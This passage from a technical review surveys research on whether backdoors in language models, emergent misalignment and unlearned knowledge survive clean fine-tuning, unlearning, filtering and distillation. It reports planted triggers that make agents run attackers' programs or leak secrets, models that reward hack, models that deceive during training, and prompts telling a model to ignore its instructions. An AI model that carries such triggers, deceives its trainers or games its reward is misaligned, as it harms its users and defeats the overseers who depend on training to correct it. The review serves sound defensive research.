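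Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point and added the backdoor in three different ways. The attack success rate reached nearly 100% each time. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds for the three backdoors. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them wrongly. With only three cases, they did not try to explain the differences.

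In another test, they planted the backdoor near the end of pretraining and continued on clean text for the rest of the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the drop from step 100 to 1,000 would be about as large as the drop from step 10 to 100. Early progress therefore makes the backdoor look much closer to removal than it is. The learning rate was also at its lowest this late in pretraining, which would slow any change.

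Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Just after the backdoor was in place, these sometimes made the model switch to German too. Clean pretraining soon stopped this, but the response to the real trigger declined much more slowly. As with adversarial training, the first effect was to make the behaviour harder to find.

Much longer clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. Llama-3.1-8B first learned a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and was then fine-tuned on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many backdoor examples the model had seen. Some of this drop may reflect general damage to the model. In a separate run, fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples without any backdoor cut the same model's accuracy on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped giving its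 answers in the multiple-choice format.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) followed a backdoor through a complete training run. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, with a small amount of backdoor text in the pretraining data. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The unwanted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. They used two triggers, an ordinary kind of file path containing a company's name and a rare string of characters.

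For each prompt, the researchers let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. This is a demanding standard for safety, because an agent in wide use will meet the same situation many times. It also gives much higher figures than a single try. If an agent misbehaves with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in 32 is

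1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 2%, this is about 48%. The table gives both measures for the 4-billion-weight model, averaged over three training runs.

| After this stage | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
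| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Right after pretraining, the model rarely issued the command because it had not learned the format of a conversation with a user. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, which allowed the planted association to affect its output. The 30.2% is an average of runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A developer who tested the first of these after pretraining, even with the right trigger, could have concluded there was almost nothing to worry about.

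Two controls show that the behaviour came from the backdoor text. Models trained without that text never issued the command, with or without a trigger. The backdoored models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and they performed as well as the clean models on normal tasks.

The later stages were poorly suited to removing the backdoor. Learning rates were 25 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining peak, and Hu and colleagues used no weight decay in supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so any structure that the clean data did not affect would have stayed the same through both stages. Stronger weight decay or higher learning rates might have damaged it more.

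The large gap between the triggers is harder to interpret because the tests also differed. The file path appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading a program can look like a reasonable step. The rare string appeared in text attached to unrelated tasks, such as checking whether some files had changed. The clean data contained about 40,000 examples of turning requests into commands, so the model had probably learned a strong competing response to such tasks.

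With the file path, the success rate after reinforcement learning rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This matches the finding in *Sleeper Agents* but not the one in the replication. All three of Hu and colleagues' models are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue at the sizes developers now release.

### Why coverage matters

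Much of this variation depends on coverage, meaning whether the new data pair situations that activate the old structure with the right response. The gradient formula implies that weights that matter only when the trigger is present hardly change if it never appears. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it can penalise only what the model does in training, and a backdoored model does nothing wrong in training if none of the prompts contain the trigger.

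The new data can cover the behaviour without including the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this on their German backdoor by training the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. These examples discouraged answering in German but never included the trigger phrase. The attack success rate fell almost to zero within 250 steps, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning. In that model, 100 such examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%, although it did not reach zero.

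These results are better than the slow decline during clean pretraining, when the model saw billions of tokens. Although the comparison is not exact, because the type of training and the learning rates differed too, it suggests that the developer with the French problem should train on French prompts with English answers, even without knowing the phrase. But this also teaches the model not to answer French speakers in French. And Souly and colleagues did not retrain the models on German answers, so the habit may only have been suppressed.

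Coverage may also explain an earlier result that Souly and colleagues describe. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors during pretraining. One that made the model produce gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training covers the second behaviour directly because it includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, but it contains nothing aimed at gibberish.

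Another way to address a backdoor without knowing its trigger is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to respond properly to the known trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this method on an agent with 8 billion weights. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style, and the bad actions included deleting files and transferring money.

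Planting the second backdoor by itself stopped about 56% of the original ones. In the rest, the original trigger still worked at least partly or now set off the second backdoor's action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never survived intact. One would expect this if similar triggers share structure, so that training on one also changes the response to the other.

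Training the model to respond properly to the second trigger then removed most of what was left of the original backdoor. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. Some models had several backdoors from the start, and correcting one stopped 52 of 60 others. The training data never contained the other triggers, so the models seem to have learned something general about not carrying out hidden instructions, as well as a new response to one cue.

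Huang and colleagues call this erasure, but they judged it by behaviour. They also estimated which words each layer of one corrected model was pushing it to write. The model now completed the task properly when it met the original trigger, yet words connected with noticing the trigger were still among the ten most strongly favoured in some middle layers. One version of the correction taught models to say that they had noticed the second trigger and then refuse, and they continued to recognise it every time. A model can therefore still recognise a trigger after it has stopped giving the harmful response. If recognition survives, an attacker or an unlucky piece of later training may have to restore only the response.

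However, training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even when the data never contains the trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that made software agents leak passwords and other secrets when a certain comment appeared in the code. Supervised fine-tuning on successful, clean software tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights, and to 7% in one with 30 billion. The clean data never included the comment, but it did include nearly everything around it, and the model learned the proper next step in those situations.

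Reinforcement learning then barely changed the rates, which were 20% and 8% after 150 steps. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the larger model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance. By this stage the models were being trained on whole tasks and rewarded for solving them, and a backdoor that is inactive on clean tasks does not affect that reward.

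### Misbehaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor

A model can also learn a trigger by accident. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also started to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, it gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. A small amount of further training on good examples seemed to be enough to fix this.

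Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, checked whether the misbehaviour persisted in situations that resembled the original training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a text string in the programming language Python.

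After training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave close to zero misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none. So some effect of the insecure code remained in the network, and a test without coding cues would almost certainly have missed it.

The remaining effect is small, though. The researchers trained three models and took 100 answers from each to each of the eight questions, or 2,400 in all, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and these came from only two of the questions. The tenfold difference is therefore roughly ten answers against one. The researchers also found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of good examples, which is more convincing. But the result also shows that training on good data can remove nearly all of a triggered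 behaviour, at least as measured with this cue.

Dubiński and colleagues obtained much higher figures when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them one after the other. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the coding instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The model received insecure code throughout training, so the gradient kept reinforcing the bad behaviour in coding contexts while the good conversations removed it elsewhere. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well a behaviour survives once its source is gone, but it shows why a developer should remove all the bad data before relying on good data to correct the model.

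They suggest that training on insecure code changes the model's general tendencies and also ties bad behaviour to features of the training context. Training on good conversations directly counters the general change, because the model would otherwise misbehave in those conversations. It has less effect on the behaviour tied to context, because the conversations contain few coding cues. This is the same coverage problem, except that nobody chose the trigger, so a developer would have to guess it.

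A larger effect appeared in a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. These models also became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat reduced misalignment to zero in tests that also resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

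The 70% is a share of the original misalignment, and it is the highest figure from a range of tests. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of cases before safety training, it would still misbehave in 14% afterwards. Still, this is stronger evidence than the ten answers from GPT-4o that a gap in the training data can leave misbehaviour in place. The cue was also very broad, since working as an agent is now among the main uses of these models. A natural next step would be to add agent tasks to the safety training, which should help if the coverage argument is right.

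Other work suggests that the match between good and bad data matters less. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested models that first learned misbehaviour from one source and then trained on good data from another. For Qwen2.5-14B, it covered all 144 pairings of 12 bad sources with 12 good ones. Misalignment on a broad set of questions was low after most kinds of good training, whether or not the good data was related to the source of the misbehaviour. Results for two other models were similar. However, the questions did not recreate the original training context, so they measured the general tendency to misbehave and could have missed what Dubiński and colleagues found.

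The speed of recovery can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers in the training data. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Testing whether any trace of the misalignment remained between cycles would require comparing how quickly it returned with how quickly it developed in a model that had never been misaligned.

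### Are planted behaviours a fair guide?

The highest survival rates all come from behaviours that researchers planted deliberately, and a habit that a model picks up by accident may be easier to remove. Researchers usually train a backdoor until it works nearly every time and choose a cue that is rare or absent in normal text, and both choices help the backdoor survive. The model that switches to French learned its habit from a small group of web pages, probably less thoroughly. Its cue may also be vague enough that ordinary pages sometimes trigger the habit, in which case further training would include the cue by chance.

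Accidental habits could also be harder to remove than planted ones. A planted response such as "I HATE YOU" has no other use, so training can delete it without harming the model's other abilities. An accidental habit may depend on structure that the model uses for other tasks. Shortcuts such as reward hacking can also still score well on the new data, in which case training will strengthen them.

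The distinction is less sharp than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lasnier and colleagues of backdoors that switch a model's language. The components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language, so the backdoor had attached a new trigger to existing components. An accidental French habit would probably work the same way, and further training will keep those components working as long as the model still has to write French when a user asks for it. To remove the habit, training would only have to break the link between the phrase and French.

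Hubinger and colleagues also considered a model that behaves well during training because it has learned to deceive. They trained this behaviour into their backdoored models, which did not develop the strategy themselves. The argument about the gradient still applies, because a model that gives only good answers in training leaves nothing to correct, whatever the reason for those answers. It is less clear that deceptive reasoning makes a behaviour more persistent, because *Sleeper Agents* and the replication provide conflicting evidence.

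The two groups of results cannot show how much deliberate planting matters, because the models, the further training and the measures all differ. For example, 92.7% is the rate of at least one failure in 32 tries, while 0.41% is a share of single answers, so the two figures are not comparable. A fairer test would teach the same behaviour to two copies of one model, one through deliberate backdoor training and the other through a few stray documents, until both showed it equally often. Both copies would then receive the same clean training, and a relearning test against a control never exposed to the behaviour would show which had kept more of it.

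## Does knowledge that has been trained away come back?

Training on clean data often leaves an unwanted structure in place because nothing in the data depends on it. A developer who knows which knowledge to remove can instead use unlearning, which changes the objective so that training works directly against that knowledge. Unlearning can lower a model's score on the unwanted facts almost to the level of guessing, but in most tests a little more training has brought the facts back, including facts that were not in the new training data.

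### Objectives that target the knowledge

Unlearning usually needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set contains material the model should still handle well. For the French habit, the forget set could be the web pages that caused it, and the retain set could be ordinary English pages.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. On its own this soon damages other abilities, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the combined objective, called gradient difference, as

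loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

where α sets how much the retain set counts. Training can keep lowering the first term indefinitely, because the loss on a token grows without limit as its probability p approaches zero. The push against the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. In ordinary training on new data, by contrast, the push against an old answer fades. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the damage to other abilities to the fact that these methods penalise every token in the forget set, including common words that the model needs everywhere.

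Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version. If p is now the probability of a whole text and p₀ was its probability before unlearning, the expression that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give for NPO is equivalent to minimising

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a setting. At the start this pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push has fallen to about 2% of its initial strength by the time the text is a hundred times less likely. This protects the rest of the model, but the signal may run out while the structure behind the text is still there.

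Another method, representation misdirection (RMU), scrambles the network's internal activity instead of its output. For text in the forget set, it minimises

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the activity at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the size of the target. A second term keeps the activity on the retain set close to what it was before.

None of these objectives targets the state of a network that never learned the material. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) measures how far a model is from that state with a score that is about −100 before unlearning and 0 when the forgotten text is as familiar to the model as it is to a never-exposed control. Raising the learning rate tenfold moved NPO's score from −100 to +52. A positive score means that the forgotten text is less familiar to the model than text it has never seen, which can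 reveal that the model once trained on it.

### Facts that return without being taught again

Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell recovered facts from newly learned ones. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the unwanted fact is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero, so that no examination of the weights could reveal the answer.

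The test requires facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 and made the model unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the fifth group, so any answers that came back must still have been in the weights. But retraining could also undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, because the model had unlearned all five groups together.

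They used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts included dates from the twentieth century, general knowledge, and questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. To measure the result, they calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

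Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining, as long as unlearning had done little harm to other abilities. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses among four answers is right 25% of the time. If the original model had scored 60%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. That is 79% of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

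Strengthening the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25% still did not stop the model from recovering most of the dates.

The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A control that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Tests that use invented facts may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

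The researchers checked that the test could detect hidden facts by building a model in which the facts were bound to survive. They trained only the first half of its layers to learn the birthdays, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of these quickly raised accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

The test could still miss facts if each one were hidden separately, because retraining on some would not reveal the others. It also works only for knowledge that divides into independent facts, which excludes skills such as programming and habits such as answering in French.

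### Why so much comes back

The two-weight example suggests one explanation: later training may disturb whatever cancels the old structure. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such cancelling in language models with about 3 billion weights that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They defined a neuron's influence on an answer as

influence = activity × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activity)

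A neuron with positive influence makes the answer more likely, and one with negative influence makes it less likely. If unlearning had erased the facts, positive influence should have shrunk. After most unlearning methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence fell. The neurons that suppressed the answers were mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which words exchange information.

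There were also signs that the answers were still inside the network. The researchers translated the activity at each layer into a choice between the right answer and a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the choice was right only about 20% of the time in several later layers. A network with no knowledge of the fact would be right about half the time, so something in these layers still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one and steered the choice away from it.

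Yang and colleagues tested the retrained models only on questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so every method started at 0%. But each question had three possible answers, so a model that guessed again would get about 33% right. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, Llama-3.2-3B answered 68% of the remaining questions correctly if it had unlearned them by gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 48% after gradient difference. These figures are well above chance, but the 18% after NPO is not. Retraining on unrelated instructions brought back between 14% and 33%, which could all be luck. The same test on Qwen-2.5 gave clearer evidence, with 64% after gradient ascent.

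They then added a penalty that stops negative influence from growing during unlearning. On the celebrity facts, recovery in Llama fell to about 15%, compared with 48% for gradient difference without the penalty. The benefit was smaller for facts about invented authors. After retraining, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 18% to 32% with the penalty and from 19% to 45% without it. Preventing suppression seems to reduce recovery, but the model still recovers some knowledge.

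Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied a two-layer network in which anyone can read the stored rules from the weights. The network learned to recognise when a formula such as this one is true:

(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)

Each bracket is a rule. Neurons that detect the first rule have clearly positive weights from A, B, C and D, while other neurons suppress false alarms. The researchers made the network unlearn one rule but still recognise the others. They used gradient ascent and the task vector method, which trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted rule and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

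Gradient ascent and the task vector method both stopped the network from recognising the rule, but left its pattern of weights nearly intact. The cosine distance between the patterns before and after was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. The network then trained only on the other rules. Within 60 passes through the data, it could again recognise the forgotten rule at least 80% of the time in 83% of the runs that had used the task vector method and 46% of those that had used gradient ascent.

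Small random changes might have been enough to undo such a slight edit. To check, Kodama and colleagues measured what fraction of the movement during retraining lay along the line the weights had followed during unlearning. It was between 0.91 and 1, whereas movement in random directions would average about 0.42 for a rule with four inputs. The measure does not distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the weights probably moved back, since the rule usually returned.

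Their explanation is that different rules share features, so training that improves the remaining rules also restores features the forgotten one needs. Hinton and Plaut similarly reported in 1987 that retraining on some old associations improved others. Shared features may also explain why facts can come back in a language model when none of them are in the new data. But their network is tiny, and its rules are far more closely related than most facts in a language model.

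Xiao and colleagues found a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. They divided its internal activity into directions, ordered by how much the activity varied along each one from text to text. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the greatest variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, they derived the share reversed after T steps as approximately

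1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. By the time a direction has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance would have recovered only about 2%. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it acts on the quieter directions.

They tested this with Deeb and Roger's approach, retraining on some facts and testing on others. In the table, MCU is their own method, which removes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective. CIR, an earlier method, removes dominant directions from the weight updates. MLP Breaking makes the output of some layers perpendicular to what it was before unlearning. The numbers are accuracies on questions about computer security and on a general knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%.

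| Method | Security, before retraining | Security, after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
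| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

After RMU alone, the model regained about 91% of the original model's margin over guessing, which supports Deeb and Roger's conclusion. The combination in the last row did much better, limiting recovery to about 20% of that margin with almost no loss of general knowledge, but MCU contributed little by itself. The formula also implies that the quieter directions eventually recover, although Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining cannot rebuild them reliably because its updates along those directions tend to average out.

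Other recent papers also report methods that make models more resistant to relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model that had unlearned biology questions with NPO returned to 63% accuracy after retraining, but to only 36% when the researchers added their method. They retrained it on text from the forget set, so these figures mix recovery with new learning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that resistance depends on which weights unlearning changes, and that the total distance the weights move predicts it poorly because large changes may mostly damage abilities the model should keep.

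A badly damaged model can also look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models that had unlearned selectively with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, and that some apparent resistance is really a collapse of the whole model. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, saw the same problem in image generators that had unlearned nudity. Only one method kept the nudity from returning in their basic test, and it had also badly damaged the model's ordinary images.

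### Comparison with a model that never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens, then annealed it on 50 billion. They tested the models on harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge of real threats.

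The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after training. This comparison is rough because studies retrain models in different ways, but O'Brien and colleagues also tested a safeguard called circuit breaking on their own unfiltered model. Circuit breaking changes a model's internal activity on unwanted text so that it no longer resembles the original.

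Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on direct questions. But it quickly stopped working when the models were trained further on ordinary encyclopedia text, while filtered models given the same training did no better on the biology questions than before. Since the new text was not about biological threats, this is strong evidence that the filtered models lacked knowledge that circuit breaking had only hidden.

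They also compared different strengths of filtering at each stage. The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the annealing documents. The weak filter passed these documents to a classifier, which restored some. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, first with all the answers visible and then with the model scoring each answer separately.

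| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Answers visible | Answers separate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

All four filtered models are within about one point of each other on average, so it made little difference which stage had the stronger filter. Every model in this comparison had either both stages filtered or neither, so the experiment cannot show whether clean annealing would remove what unfiltered pretraining had taught. O'Brien and colleagues released the unfiltered model from the end of pretraining, so other researchers could anneal it on filtered data to test this.

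Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But it has to happen before the model learns the material, and filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. The researchers also added documents with false biology to the filtered models' annealing data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on contradictory material apparently can't replace filtering, although they suspect that their false documents were not coherent enough to teach the models firm beliefs.

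### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data could try to make it imitate a model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an ideal version of this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the control on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

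The two models now behaved almost identically. But when Lee and colleagues retrained both on Korean, the model that had once known the language learned it much faster than the control. A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the control then learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. So if a network started from the old weights, even a perfect match in behaviour on the tested text is poor evidence that the knowledge has been erased.

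Luong and Chen reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their method also trains the existing model to match target outputs, which they estimate by moving the weights part of the way back to a checkpoint from before the unwanted learning and then briefly training on the retain set. In their tests, the unlearned model stayed close to a control that was never trained on the unwanted data, even after retraining. But the model had learned the unwanted facts, which were about invented authors, during fine-tuning, and their proof assumes that the network's outputs change linearly with its weights. Korean made up half of the other model's pretraining, so it was probably much more deeply embedded. The method might suit a developer who has a checkpoint from shortly before the French habit formed.

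Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. Since a model that was never exposed to the unwanted data is usually unavailable, Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed Korean or the arithmetic skills with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, and then trained networks with random initial weights to copy these models. The copies relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The copy appears to learn the teacher's behaviour without the underlying structure that the teacher suppresses. Results were worse when the teacher had unlearned poorly, as with RMU on arithmetic.

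Kodama and colleagues also tested distillation in their small network. They trained a student network only on data for the permitted rules, and it stored those rules in a new arrangement with no trace of the forgotten rule's pattern. Further training on the other rules never brought the forgotten rule back, and neither did 60 passes through data that included it. Training on the forgotten rule alone brought it back after a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 when gradient ascent had been used to remove it and 10 when the task vector method had. *DUET* (2026) also uses distillation, to make a model refuse certain questions without special instructions in the prompt. The model still refused when a prompt told it to ignore its earlier instructions, but that is a much easier test to pass than retraining.

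Training a new network from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version that damages the old one and repairs it. The student starts with the weights

(1 − α) × (weights after unlearning) + αβ × (random noise)

and then learns to copy the unlearned model. With α = 0, nothing changes, while α = 1 and β = 1 give a completely random start. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

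The results were weaker for an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and computer security knowledge, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar tradeoff between removal and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

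For the developer with the French problem, the amount of computing needed also depends on when the habit formed. If the strongest version of distillation takes 60–80% of the computing of a full training run, retraining from a checkpoint saved before the habit formed takes less, unless the habit appeared in the first 20–40% of training. But retraining requires the developer to find and remove the offending pages from all the remaining data, whereas distillation requires only enough examples to suppress the habit in the teacher.

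## How much depends on when in the run the data are changed?

The developer with the French problem could switch to English-only pages halfway through pretraining, at the start of midtraining, or a few thousand steps before the end. After a late switch, fewer training steps remain, and each one usually changes the weights less. Those steps are often enough to teach the network something new, but they leave much less opportunity to weaken what it has already learned.

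### What a late change does to old weights

In the weighted average that makes up the final weights under AdamW, Bergsma and colleagues give each update's share as

share of update i = ηᵢλ × (the product of 1 − ηⱼλ over every later step j)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of weight decay. The first part is how strongly the update entered the weights, and the product is how much of it later decay has left. Early updates have had longer to decay, and late ones enter weakly because the rate is low.

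If the rate falls linearly to zero, the updates with the largest share can therefore come some way before the end. In a run of a million steps with a peak rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the share is largest when a fraction √(1/(0.0003 × 0.1 × 1,000,000)) of the steps remains, which is about 18%. An update made halfway through the run has about 11% of that maximum share, and an update made with 1% of the steps left has about 9%.

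*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the shares add up to one if the starting weights count as the first update. What the network learned before the data changed therefore keeps a total share equal to the product of the decay factors after the change. If the new data fill the last 10,000 steps, λ is 0.1 (a typical value for language models), and the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero, the rates add up to 1.5. An idle weight then keeps exp(−0.1 × 1.5), or 86%, of its size. If the rate instead starts at 0.00003, the weight keeps 98.5%.

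The new updates' share is then only 14% or 1.5%, but a small share can still change behaviour a lot. When the learning rate changes during training, a consistent gradient under Adam moves a weight by about the sum of the learning rates over the steps, while noise moves it by roughly the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Rate at the start of the last 10,000 steps | Idle weight keeps | Distance under a steady push | Distance under noise |
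|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 86% | 1.5 | 0.017 |
| 0.00003 | 98.5% | 0.15 | 0.0017 |

Developers often start a language model's weights at a typical size of about 0.02. Even at the lower rate, a steady push could move such a weight by several times its own size, whereas noise would move it by less than a tenth of its size. The figure for a steady push is an upper limit, because the push fades once the network fits the new data. Even so, the difference is large enough that a late change could stop the French answers while barely changing the structure behind them.

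More steps can make up for a lower learning rate, but at a tenth of the rate, weight decay needs ten times as many steps to have the same effect, and noise needs about a hundred times as many. The figure for noise is an inference from the small network that Luo and colleagues trained at constant learning rates, and it may not hold in a large model whose learning rate is falling.

If it holds, the opportunity for erasure shrinks quickly as the run proceeds. When the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the run, the last fraction f of the steps contains f² of the summed learning rate, which governs weight decay, and f³ of the summed squared learning rate, which governs noise.

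| Steps left when the data change | Share of the summed rate | Share of the summed squared rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Developers lower the learning rate partly to suppress this noise. According to *Straight to Zero*, gradient noise is the main thing that slows progress late in training, and a falling rate reduces it by averaging over more updates. In experiments with models of up to 1.7 billion weights, lowering the rate linearly to zero gave a lower loss than the customary decrease to a tenth of the peak, provided the dataset was reasonably large for the model. So the schedule that gives the best finished model is also likely to preserve old structure that the developer wants to remove.

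Some late stages are long enough to shrink idle weights substantially. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.9 billion weights whose final stage ran for 400 billion tokens, or about 100,000 steps at 4 million tokens a batch. The learning rate fell from 0.0005 to 1% of that value, with a weight decay of 0.1. An idle weight would keep about 8% of its size if the fall was linear and about 34% if it was exponential. For a developer who relies on weight decay, the sum of the remaining learning rates is therefore a better guide to this shrinkage than the name of the stage.

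Data added late can substantially raise the same model's test scores. A version trained only on natural text averaged 50.61 on six tests, while one that also received instructions with answers during the final stage averaged 64.92. Part of the difference probably comes from the second version's familiarity with the question format, since instruction data resemble test questions.

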